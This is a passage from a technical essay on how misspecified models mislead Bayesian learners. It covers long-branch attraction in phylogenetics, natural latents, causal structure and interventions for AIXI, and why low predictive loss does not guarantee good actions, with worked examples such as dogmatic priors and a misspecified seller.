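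Misspecification can also produce a wrong family tree. Suppose species A is most closely related to B, and C to D, but A and C have evolved much faster than the other two. Branch length in the tree measures genetic change, so A and C have long branches. DNA has only four letters, so A and C will often arrive at the same letter independently. If the model of sequence change assigns too low a probability to these coincidences, the posterior favors a tree that groups A with C, in which the shared letters come from common descent. Biologists call this long-branch attraction.

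Mar, Harlow and Ragan (2005), in *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data*, measured how often Bayesian analysis finds the wrong tree in such cases. They simulated proteins of 1,000 amino acids on trees of seven species, and made one or two branches between 5 and 70 times as long as the others. In the simulations, some positions in the protein changed faster than others. The analysis used a standard table of how readily each amino acid replaces another, which was also the table behind half of the simulated data. The other half came from a table for mammalian mitochondria. For each combination, Mar and colleagues analyzed 50 datasets at each of eight branch lengths, or 400 in total. With a uniform prior on branch lengths, the numbers of wrong trees were:

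| Model used in the analysis | One long branch | Two long branches |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36 | 87 |
| Wrong replacement table | 39 | 105 |
| Same speed at all positions | 46 | 237 |
| Both faults | 50 | 244 |

Mar and colleagues list the third row under "no model violation" because its replacement table was correct, but a model with a single speed was wrong for these data. With two long branches, assuming a single speed raised the error rate from 22% to 59%, while the wrong table raised it only to 26%. Fast-changing positions produce most of the coincidences, and a single-speed model underestimates these coincidences. The same fault produced the high confidence in wrong trees in Yang and Zhu's star-tree simulations. When the replacement table was correct, about three quarters of the wrong trees with two long branches placed those branches next to each other. The branch lengths were deliberately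 extreme, though. Most of the errors occurred when one branch was 20 or more times as long as the others, and Mar and colleagues doubt that researchers could still recognize such proteins as related.

Kolaczkowski and Thornton (2009) argued in *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics* that more data might not remove errors like the 87 made under the correct model. They simulated DNA from a star tree with two long and two short branches and analyzed it with the correct model of sequence change. With sequences of moderate length, the analysis grouped the long branches together in over 70% of datasets, and the bias grew with longer sequences. They traced the bias to averaging over the unknown length of the inner branch. The true length was zero, but at every positive length, chance matches between the long branches count as evidence that the two species are related.

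Kolaczkowski and Thornton suggested that Bayesian inference might fail in the same way when the true tree has no such simultaneous split. But Steel (2010) proved in *Consistency of Bayesian inference of resolved phylogenetic trees* that the chance that the most probable tree is the true one tends to 1 as the data grow, if every branch of the true tree has positive length, the model is correct and identifiable, and the prior excludes no tree. Steel reports that Kolaczkowski and Thornton had already withdrawn their suggestion in a correction. The theorem does not cover wrong models. In Kolaczkowski and Thornton's simulations with strongly wrong models, Bayesian inference grouped the long branches together even when every branch of the true tree had positive length.

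A test of the model's fit can give some warning. Chen, Kenney and colleagues (2019), in *Testing adequacy for DNA substitution models*, simulated long-branch data and analyzed it with a single wrong model, which was nearly right for half of the datasets and badly wrong for the rest. They used maximum likelihood, which chooses the tree and branch lengths that give the data the highest probability. When their test rejected the model, the analysis often gave strong support to the wrong tree, which groups the long branches together. The analysis favored the true tree when the test did not reject the model, and if it still chose the wrong tree, the support was weaker.

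### Where a program represents temperature

AIXI's universal class includes programs with double exponential groups and programs in which some positions change faster than others. In a computable world, its forecasts therefore converge to the true probabilities, and errors from a badly fitting class do not last. However, hidden variables can still be non-identifiable. For example, a bell curve whose variance is drawn from an exponential distribution produces exactly a double exponential distribution. One program can generate the data from a single double exponential group, and another can first choose among infinitely many bell-shaped groups with different widths. Both give every observation the same probability, so AIXI never learns how many groups there are.

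The relative weight AIXI gives the two programs depends only on their lengths, which depend on the choice of universal machine. This choice can permanently affect AIXI's estimates of latent variables, even though its effect on forecasts shrinks as data accumulate.

It may not be clear what AIXI's estimate of a latent variable is. Its posterior is over whole programs, whose parts are not labeled. One program might store the temperature of a gas as a number, another might track the speeds of the molecules, and a third might compute the readings in some way that corresponds to neither. To get an estimate of the temperature, someone would have to supply a rule for each program to compute it from the program's internal state. The loss bound does not constrain these rules. Replacing every program with one that has the same length and output but different internal states would leave *M* and all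 its guarantees unchanged.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which latent variables must have a counterpart in any other model that makes the same predictions. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observations or groups of observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each agent's latent variable must satisfy mediation, meaning that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given the variable's value, as they would be if it were a hidden common cause that explained the whole connection between them.

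Alice's variable is a natural latent if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine its value on their own. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature nearly meets both conditions for two well-separated regions. The detailed state of either region reveals the temperature, and the two states are independent given the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses.

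The exact case has a short proof. By redundancy, Alice's variable equals both *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂), so these two quantities always agree. Given Bob's variable, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are too. Independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so each value of Bob's variable determines the value of Alice's.

No weaker condition would guarantee this. Bob could use *X*₁ as his latent variable, since *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given *X*₁, or he could use *X*₂. For his variable to determine Alice's in both cases, hers must be a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If each observation only nearly determines Alice's variable, the theorem still guarantees that Bob's variable nearly determines it.

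Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity accounts for all the dependence between the observations and can be computed from either one alone, a condition called redundancy. The variables that are most hidden fail this condition because their values can't be read from each observation separately. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, so it does not apply to a true model of evolution and a misspecified one that predicts different sequences.

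Even a natural latent can have the wrong value. If the thermometer readings in the two simulated rooms reveal the temperature up to a fixed offset, each program's temperature is a function of the other's, but the two still differ by 5 degrees. The theorem also does not identify which part of a program represents the variable. The complete string of random bits that a program uses always satisfies mediation, because it determines both observations. The temperature is then a function of that string, even if no smaller part of the program represents it.

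## Wrong causal structure

Hypotheses that predict the same observations may still make different predictions about what would happen if someone intervened. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. An agent that mistakes the barometer for a cause can still forecast the weather well, but it will fail if it tries to prevent a storm by holding the needle up. Wrong causal structure is the last failure on Demski and Garrabrant's list.

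### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. In the weather example, air pressure is the parent of both the barometer reading and the storm. The graph splits the joint probability of all the variables into one factor for each:

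$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n)=\prod_{j}P(x_j\mid \mathrm{pa}_j)$$

where pa with the subscript *j* stands for the values of the parents of *x*ⱼ.

Seeing a low reading makes low pressure more probable, and therefore a storm too. To predict the effect of setting the barometer to a low reading, one deletes the barometer's own factor, because the pressure no longer determines the reading, and keeps the other factors unchanged. Low pressure and a storm then keep their ordinary probabilities. Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, writes P(*Y* | *X*) for the probability of *Y* after seeing *X*, and P(*Y* | do(*X*)) for the probability after setting *X*.

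A probability distribution does not determine a causal graph without further assumptions. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) sets out the usual ones. Under the Markov condition, once a variable's parents (its direct causes) are known, only its own direct or indirect effects can further help to predict it. Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that variables are independent only where the Markov condition makes them so. It fails when two effects cancel. For example, a drug may raise blood pressure directly and lower it by the same amount through a hormone, so that the data show no connection between the drug and blood pressure. Researchers also commonly assume that no two observed variables share a hidden cause.

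Even if all this holds and the data are unlimited, many methods find only a class of graphs that imply the same independences, as *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) notes. For example, *X* and *Z* are independent given *Y* if *X* causes *Y* and *Y* causes *Z*, if both arrows are reversed, or if *Y* causes both *X* and *Z*, so independence tests cannot distinguish these three graphs. They can distinguish the graph in which *X* and *Z* both cause *Y*, because *X* and *Z* are then independent but become dependent given *Y*.

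### Two copies of a hidden bit

Suppose a hidden fair bit *U* takes a new value at each step, and two visible bits, *X* and *Y*, each copy it correctly 90% of the time. *X* and *Y* agree when both copies are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. An agent has three hypotheses, none of which includes *U*: *X* causes *Y*, *Y* causes *X*, or the two are independent. In the first, *X* is a fair bit and *Y* copies it correctly 82% of the time. In the second, *Y* is the fair bit and *X* copies it with the same accuracy.

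| Hypothesis | Loss per pair (bits) | *Y* = 1 after seeing *X* = 1 | *Y* = 1 after setting *X* = 1 | *X* = 1 after setting *Y* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *U* causes both (the truth) | 1.68 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *X* causes *Y* | 1.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| *Y* causes *X* | 1.68 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Independent | 2.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both causal hypotheses give every pair of bits its true probability, so no predictor can have a lower expected loss. The "independent" hypothesis loses 0.32 bits more per pair and soon has almost no weight. The causal hypotheses keep their relative prior weights however much data arrives. If all three hypotheses started with equal weight, each causal hypothesis ends up with a weight of one half, and the agent's regret against either settles at 0.585 bits. The agent then gives *Y* = 1 a probability of 0.66 after setting *X* to 1, although the true probability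 is 0.5. If the prior had strongly favored "*X* causes *Y*", the agent's probability would be close to 0.82.

Experiments would expose this error but not correct it. Whenever the agent sets *X*, "*X* causes *Y*" loses 0.38 bits more than the truth on average, and "*Y* causes *X*" loses just as much when the agent sets *Y*. If the agent sets both equally often, the two hypotheses are tied, and their relative weights swing like those of the 0.4 and 0.6 coins. Once experiments make up more than about 63% of the data, the "independent" hypothesis overtakes both, because it predicts every experiment correctly. But the agent then no longer expects *X* and *Y* to agree when it only observes them.

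Adding the true hypothesis to the class helps only if the agent experiments. While the agent only observes, the true hypothesis assigns the data the same probability as the two false causal ones do, so its probability never rises relative to theirs. Realizability is therefore not enough for the agent to learn the causal structure, just as it was not enough for latent variables that no data can identify.

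### Causal discovery when assumptions fail

Researchers who infer causal graphs from real data can rarely exclude a hidden *U*. Yi, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, ran twelve methods more than 70,000 times on simulated data that violated eight common assumptions. Of the methods below, PC tests variables for independence and GES searches for the graph with the best score. NOTEARS and DAGMA fit the strengths of all arrows at once by gradient descent, with a constraint that excludes cycles. For linear data with ten variables, the average numbers of missing, superfluous or reversed arrows were:

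| Method | Assumptions met | Hidden common causes | Measurement error | Rescaled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.6 | 27.9 | 25.9 | 26.7 |
| PC | 12.4 | 18.1 | 19.4 | 12.4 |
| GES | 13.8 | 25.9 | 20.2 | 13.8 |
| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 18.0 |
| DAGMA | 1.2 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 17.9 |

With hidden common causes, the gradient-based methods make six to seven times as many errors as when the assumptions hold. These methods still perform much better than PC and GES, and Yi and colleagues emphasize the robustness of the gradient-based methods. Another measure counts the ordered pairs of variables, out of 90, for which the graph implies the wrong effect on one variable of setting the other. Hidden common causes raise this count from 1.8 to 9.5 for NOTEARS.

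Rescaling all variables to the same variance raises it to 60.5, nearly as bad as random guessing. In the original simulations, every variable had the same amount of noise and the variances tended to grow along the arrows, which revealed the arrows' direction. Rescaling removes this clue. PC does not use it, so its results stay the same. The comparison also makes all of the methods look better than they are, because Yi and colleagues chose the best settings for each dataset, which requires knowing the true graph.

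Methods for inferring causes make many errors even on data with a time order, which should make the task easier because an effect cannot precede its cause. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods for such data against 33 assumption violations at five levels of severity, in about 30 million runs. For effects of earlier values on later ones, the best single method made 0.41 errors per true arrow on average, where a graph without any arrows would score 1. PCMCI, which relies on independence tests, scored 0.60, slightly worse than using simple correlations between earlier and later values (0.58). When the methods looked only for delays shorter than the longest true one, the error of the method that had scored 0.41 rose to 0.78. For effects within a single time step, the best method scored 0.515 even when the assumed delays were correct. These scores are also optimistic,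 because they use whichever cutoff between arrows and non-arrows best matches the true graph.

*Mask2Cause* (2026) reports an experiment similar to the example with *U*, in which a hidden variable drives four of ten observed ones. On linear data, the method's scores for false arrows among these four were 10% to 22% higher than for other false arrows. On data from Lorenz-96, a chaotic model of the atmosphere, the difference was only 1%, so a hidden cause does not always raise these scores much.

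Success at a task may reveal little about such errors. In *CausaLab* (2026), a test environment for causal discovery by AI systems, some hidden disturbances made the recovered graphs less accurate but barely changed task accuracy. Allowing one variable to have outgoing arrows improved prediction but made the graph worse.

### What AIXI can learn by acting

AIXI's universal class includes the program that draws *U* and copies it twice, so the common-cause hypothesis is available to AIXI. AIXI also acts, and if one of its actions sets *X*, the "*X* causes *Y*" program loses 0.38 bits per trial relative to the true program. If the false program is 10 bits shorter, about 26 such trials cancel that advantage on average.

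If AIXI never sets *X*, nothing corrects the error. The loss bound covers only what follows the actions AIXI takes, and programs that differ only about an untried action keep their relative weights forever. If AIXI's class contained only the true program and the false one, and the false one were 10 bits shorter, AIXI would expect *Y* = 1 with a probability of almost 0.82 if it set *X* to 1, however long it had watched. The false program makes a single copy with an accuracy of 0.82, and the true one makes two copies with an accuracy of 0.9, so which is actually shorter depends on the universal machine.

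Janzing and Schölkopf argue that description length can still be evidence about causes. Their algorithmic Markov condition replaces statistical independence with a comparison of program lengths. Two strings are dependent if the shortest program that prints both is much shorter than the shortest programs for each string added together. If two people write down the same random string of 1,000 bits, a joint program saves about 1,000 bits, so one copied from the other or both copied from a third source. If both write down the first 1,000 bits of π, a joint program saves very little, and they may just have had the same idea. AIXI's prior supports the same inference, since it gives much more weight to programs that generate the random string once and copy it, but it does not settle who copied from whom.

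For probability distributions, Janzing and Schölkopf accept a causal graph only if the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of separate descriptions of the graph's factors. Suppose a heater is on half of the time, and the room temperature varies around 23 degrees when it is on and around 17 when it is off, in both cases with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. If the heater causes the temperature, the factors are a fair coin and a bell curve that the heater shifts. In the reversed graph, the temperature comes first, with a two-peaked distribution, and at temperature *y* the heater is on with probability

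$$\tfrac12\bigl(1+\tanh(3(y-20))\bigr)$$

The center of this curve must lie exactly halfway between the two peaks, and its steepness must match their distance and width. The two factors therefore share information that the reversed graph does not explain, so Janzing and Schölkopf reject that graph.

AIXI's prior has only a weak form of this preference. Janzing and Schölkopf add up the lengths of the factors separately, so they count the numbers shared by the reversed graph's factors twice. A program for the reversed graph can store these numbers once and use them in both factors. It then needs to be longer than the true program only by about the length of the instructions for computing the curve, however many digits the numbers have.

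The same difference affects faithfulness. Janzing and Schölkopf point out that effects cancel exactly with probability zero if their strengths are independent draws from a continuous distribution. In AIXI's class, however, a program can make one strength the negative of another with a few extra bits, so worlds with exact cancellation have positive prior weight.

Their rule cannot choose between "*X* causes *Y*" and "*Y* causes *X*", because the joint distribution is symmetric and its factors have equally long descriptions in both directions. In other cases, the rule can indicate that a class is incomplete. If no graph passes, they suspect a hidden common cause, biased selection of the data or a causal cycle. Bayes' rule cannot indicate this, because it only compares the hypotheses in the class with each other. But their rule is hard to test on data. Nobody can compute the lengths of the shortest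 descriptions, and *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) repeats an earlier objection that one can never determine a joint distribution completely.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

An agent that knows the true structure can still make the same error as one that believes "*X* causes *Y*". Suppose it has watched someone who sees *U* and sets *X* equal to *U* 90% of the time, and has learned that *U* influences both *X* and *Y*. Now the agent sets *X* to 1 itself, without seeing *U*. If it treats its own action as an observation, it becomes 90% sure that *U* is 1 and gives *Y* = 1 a probability of 0.82. The correct probability is 0.5, because the agent's choice does not depend on *U*.

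The error can grow as the agent acts. If *U* stays the same while the agent sets three such bits to 1, the agent's odds that *U* is 1 rise to 729 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%, although it has learned nothing about *U*.

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, calls this learning from one's own actions. It is a danger for agents that learn by imitation, because their hypotheses must generate actions as well as observations. The remedy, which Ortega developed with Daniel Braun in papers of 2009 and 2010, is to leave the probabilities of the agent's own actions out of Bayes' rule:

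$$w(h\mid a_1o_1\ldots a_to_t)\ \propto\ w(h)\prod_{k=1}^{t}h(o_k\mid a_1o_1\ldots a_{k-1}o_{k-1}\,a_k)$$

Each hypothesis gains or loses weight only according to the probabilities it gave to the observations. Choosing an action does not change the weights until the next observation arrives. Ortega applies this rule to a universal mixture over programs that generate whole interactions.

Ordinary AIXI already follows the rule, because it treats its actions as inputs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* deliberately departs from this rule by letting its agents treat their own actions as evidence about similar agents. That is reasonable when the same program produces both agents' choices, but in the example nothing connects the agent's choice to *U*.

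### When success requires a causal model

Some theorems go in the opposite direction, from an agent's success to a causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study decisions whose payoff depends on the environment but which do not affect it, such as bets and diagnoses. The agent must decide well after any variable in the environment is changed, for example by being set to a fixed value, and after random mixtures of such changes. It knows which change or mixture applies. If it always decides optimally, its decisions are enough to identify the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff, in almost all decision problems.

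The proof relies on finding mixtures at which the best decision changes. Suppose the agent bets on the value of *Y*, and someone sets *X* to 1 with probability *p* and otherwise sets *Y* to 0. Under "*X* causes *Y*", the probability of *Y* = 1 is 0.82*p*, so the best bet changes from 0 to 1 at *p* = 0.61. An observer could calculate the 0.82 from this switching point. In the true world, the probability is 0.5*p*, and 0 is the better bet for every *p* below 1. At *p* = 0.9, an agent that believed "*X* causes *Y*" would bet on 1 and win 45% of the time instead of 55%.

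If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the recovered model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough for nearly optimal decisions.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace the changes in the environment with a range of goals. Their agent observes the complete state of a finite world whose rules never change and in which it can get from any state to any other. For every goal that consists of at most *n* successive subgoals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

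$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method asks the agent to choose between two incompatible goals, for example that the action leads to the state at most *k* times in a series of attempts, or that it does so more than *k* times. The agent's choice indicates which goal is easier to achieve, and repeating the question for different *k* narrows down *P*. For *P* = 0.5, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points, but for rare transitions the estimate may still be wrong by a large factor. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have such a model, even if it pursues them optimally.

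In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) extends this approach to agents that see only part of their environment, may act at random and need to do well only on average. The agent bets on whether an event will follow a given sequence of actions. If its chance of winning is on average 1% lower, in relative terms, than the best possible, then wrong bets on events with a true chance above 70% or below 30% make up at most about 1.8% of all its bets. These bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half. To find the probability itself, one must also let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav obtain a predictive model from optimal agents in partly observed settings by resetting the environment and probing the agent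 repeatedly.

Nayebi notes that the recovered model describes the effects of the agent's actions, provided that choosing an action is an intervention, but generally doesn't describe the causal links between parts of the same state. If *X* and *Y* appear together and no action sets either of them, an agent can succeed at every goal without any information about which causes which.

AIXI's loss bound does not satisfy the premise of these theorems. The theorems assume an agent that succeeds after every change or at every goal in a large set, including ones it has never encountered. The bound covers only a single history and the actions AIXI took in it. If AIXI has only watched *X* and *Y*, it may favor "*X* causes *Y*" and bet wrongly at *p* = 0.9, even though its regret against the true program is within the bound. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its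 training data do not identify. More watching would therefore not make AIXI's bets reliable when someone sets *X*. AIXI would have to see the results of such interventions, or have a prior that happened to favor the right program.

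## Why low predictive loss does not secure good actions

A wrong belief about an action that AIXI never takes adds nothing to its log loss, but it can lower AIXI's reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action after every possible history, and its value in an environment is the total reward that an agent following it can expect there. AIXI's original formula adds up rewards to the end of a fixed lifetime. For an endless future, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, give the reward at step *k* a discount weight γ with the subscript *k*, so that the weights have a finite sum. They then divide by the sum of the remaining weights:

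$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(x_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbf{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k\,\Big|\,x_{<t}\Bigr],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k$$

Here π is the policy and μ is the environment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the value. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the next reward has a weight of one tenth in the value.

The loss bound covers only the observations and rewards that followed AIXI's own actions. Suppose an agent knows that lever A always gives a reward of 1/2, and that lever B either always gives 1 or always gives 0. If the agent assigns probability *p* to B always giving 1, trying B once and then keeping the better lever has a value of *p* + 0.45(1 − *p*). Staying with A has a value of 0.5, so trying B is worthwhile only if *p* is above 1/11. An agent that starts with *p* at 5% never tries B. If B in fact gives 1, the agent forgoes half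 of the available reward forever. Its log loss is zero and its class contains the true hypothesis, but that hypothesis stays at 5% because pulling A provides no evidence about B.

### An environment that pays for the other button

An artificial example shows that AIXI can have low predictive loss and still receive the lowest possible reward. At each step, an agent chooses between two buttons, and the environment computes which one AIXI would press after the history so far. The environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent presses the other button and 0 otherwise. AIXI therefore receives 0 at every step, while a policy that always pressed the button AIXI would not press would receive 1 at every step.

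AIXI still predicts very well. Its class contains the hypothesis that the reward is always 0, and if the program for this hypothesis is 20 bits long, AIXI's total log loss over an infinite future is at most about 20 bits. The environment itself is outside the class because no program computes its rewards. Running such a program for both buttons after any history would reveal AIXI's choice, which no program can compute.

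AIXI does not escape by experimenting, because whichever button it decides to try gives no reward. In the long run, it expects almost no reward from any policy, including the one that would earn 1 at every step. Since its total predictive loss is finite, the probability it gives to receiving only zeros from now on tends to 1, so the value it expects from its own policy tends to 0. AIXI follows this policy because no other has a higher expected value, so the value it expects from every other policy tends to 0 as well.

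An agent that chose a button by flipping a coin would earn a reward of 1 about half of the time, because the environment computes AIXI's choice and not the flip. No physical environment could compute AIXI's choices, but an ordinary program can contain a copy of a computable agent and reward that agent by the same rule.

In a related example by Leike and Hutter, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the first action is the one AIXI takes, and a reward of 1 forever otherwise. This environment is in AIXI's class, because a program for it needs to store only one action. AIXI's value is again 0, but this time because a single mistake is permanent, whereas with the two buttons it gets a new chance at every step.

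### What the optimality theorems assume

AIXI is optimal by definition in one sense: its policy has the highest value under its own mixture. This value is a weighted average over the hypotheses:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}=\sum_h w(h)\,V^{\pi}_h$$

AIXI's policy maximizes the sum of its values across all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. This holds whichever environment is the true one, because the sum does not depend on which one that is. It gives a modest guarantee if the true environment has positive prior weight. If that weight is 1/1024, a policy whose value there is 0.5 higher than AIXI's must fall short of AIXI by at least 0.5/1024 in the weighted sum over the other hypotheses. If the weight is zero, there is no such limit on how much better another policy may do in the true environment.

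Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property in the universal class. If a second policy does better than the first in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Some program reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever for the first policy's action and 0 forever for any other. The second policy does worse in that environment, so it is not at least as good in every environment.

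The convergence theorem for values applies only if the true environment is in the class. AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value then converges to the true value with probability one, because of the merging of opinions. If the environment is not in the class, the estimate can fail to converge to the true value. For example, suppose the reward at each step is either 0 or 1, whichever has the lower probability under *M*. AIXI's forecast of the next reward then tends to one half, though the environment has already fixed that reward at 0 or 1. In the button example, the estimate does converge to the true value, which is 0.

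An agent can correctly estimate the value of its policy even when the policy is poor. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recounts that Laurent Orseau and others disproved the conjecture that AIXI's behavior would become optimal in every computable environment. A Bayesian agent does learn to act optimally in some narrower classes of environments. For example, it does so in those with fixed rules where it can always return to any state, provided that it looks ever farther ahead as time passes.

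Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, explores more than AIXI does. The agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior, follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and later draws again. In the two-lever example, it draws "B pays 1" with probability 5%, so it needs 20 draws on average to discover the better lever.

In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) have the agent act on each hypothesis it samples until the remaining steps carry only a small fraction of the total discounted weight. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the last, the first 44 steps carry 99% of the weight. They prove that the expected gap between the best possible value and the agent's value tends to zero in every environment of a countable class.

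The proof relies on the true hypothesis μ being in the class. Its posterior weight stays away from zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and trying its best policy. The same applies to every other hypothesis that keeps a positive weight. Because the agent tries all these policies, merging of opinions forces the surviving hypotheses to agree about their results. If the agent now draws a hypothesis ρ, and π with the subscript μ or ρ is the best policy under that hypothesis, then

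$$V_\mu^{\pi_\mu}\;\approx\;V_\rho^{\pi_\mu}\;\le\;V_\rho^{\pi_\rho}\;\approx\;V_\mu^{\pi_\rho}$$

The policy that is best under ρ therefore does nearly as well in the true environment as the best possible policy. But if no hypothesis is true, the agent may never draw one whose best policy works well in the true environment.

Even with a true hypothesis, the guarantee allows the agent to make serious mistakes infinitely often, as long as their probability tends to zero. The agent also has no reason to avoid traps, since all actions in a trap are equally bad and therefore count as optimal. Leike and colleagues give an example in which exploration loses a lot of reward. A slot machine has 101 arms, of which one pays 0.99, one pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 100 steps, an ordinary Bayesian agent that discounts the future strongly enough stays with the 0.99 arm and earns about 1 less than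 the maximum. Thompson sampling tries about 50 arms before it finds the best one, and earns about 50 less than the maximum.

### Priors that keep AIXI from exploring

AIXI's failure to try promising actions can extend far beyond the lever example. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow any chosen computable policy π, however poor, as long as π's expected value stays above a small number ε.

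They first define an environment ρ that behaves exactly like the original mixture ξ while the agent follows π. After the first deviation, it pays 0 forever. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\rho+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

While the agent follows π, both parts give every observation the same probability, so their relative weights never change. A deviation can earn reward only under the second part, which has ε/(1 + ε) of the weight. If ε is 0.01, AIXI expects a value of at most 0.0099 from any deviation, so it deviates only if it expects no more than that from following π.

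This prior barely weakens the loss bound. Every hypothesis keeps at least 1/200 of its old weight, so the limit on AIXI's regret rises by less than 8 bits. The class still contains every computable environment. A change of prior that raises the bound by a few bits can therefore make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess of the next bit in a computable sequence, and the policy π guesses only every third bit correctly. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI earns an average of 1/3 per step, less than the 1/2 it would earn by guessing at random. Its forecasts of its own rewards still converge to the truth, so it comes to predict correctly that two out of three of its guesses will earn nothing, but it still follows π.

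Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a lifetime of *m* steps. Each program begins with *m* random bits, and each bit determines whether to swap the agent's two actions at one step before the environment receives them. Averaged over these bits, the rewards do not depend on the actions, so every policy is optimal under the mixture. Every program is also longer than *m* bits, so the loss bound permits AIXI to lose more than one bit at every step.

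Prediction depends much less on the choice of universal machine than action does. Changing the machine adds a constant to the loss bound, but no comparable theorem holds for AIXI's value. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its value under the universal mixture. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when the mixture is defined by another, and for a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

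The machines behind both priors are unnatural, as Leike and Hutter acknowledge. One could require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but one would then have to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to define a natural machine mathematically but did not succeed. Leike also extends the construction beyond the universal class, to classes that do not contain their own mixture, by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes deviations and giving the copy much more weight.

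Extra exploration can overcome such priors. Thompson sampling is one method, and another is Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which adds phases in which the agent seeks as much information as possible. The agent's average shortfall from the best possible value then tends to zero in every environment of the universal class. But the agent must take exploratory actions that it expects to greatly reduce its reward or be very dangerous.

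### A seller with the wrong demand curve

An agent with a small class of hypotheses may have to act when all of them are wrong, and exploration alone does not solve this problem. Economists have studied such agents since the 1970s. In 1991, Nyarko described a monopolist who chooses between two prices and updates his beliefs about two models of demand, both false. As Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) recount in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, the monopolist never settles on one price.

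Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, work out a similar numerical case. A seller can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns 68 on average and the high price 20. The seller believes that average sales equal *a* − *b* × price, with *a* between 33 and 40 and *b* between 3 and 3.5. The correct values, 42 and 4, lie outside these ranges.

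| Prices charged so far | Best-fitting *a* and *b* | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 40 and 3 | 68 | 100 |
| Always 10 | from 33 and 3.1 to 37 and 3.5 | 54 to 60 | 20 |
| 2 in 35 of 36 periods | 40 and 3.33 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

If the seller charges only the low price, one of its hypotheses predicts average sales perfectly, but that hypothesis makes the high price look better. If it charges only the high price, many hypotheses fit perfectly, and all of them make the low price look better. The seller therefore cannot settle on either price, even though each produces data that it can predict as well as if it knew the truth.

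The last row is what Esponda and Pouzo call a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Every action the agent takes must be optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs may include only the best-fitting hypotheses. These are the hypotheses with the lowest KL divergence from the truth, weighted by how often the agent takes each action. When the seller charges the two prices in a ratio of 35 to 1, both are equally good under the best-fitting hypothesis, so the seller has no reason to abandon either.

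Esponda and colleagues explain how behavior can approach such a point. Let σ with the subscript *t* be the share of periods up to time *t* in which the seller charged the low price. Then

$$\sigma_{t+1}=\sigma_t+\frac{1}{t+1}\,(z_{t+1}-\sigma_t)$$

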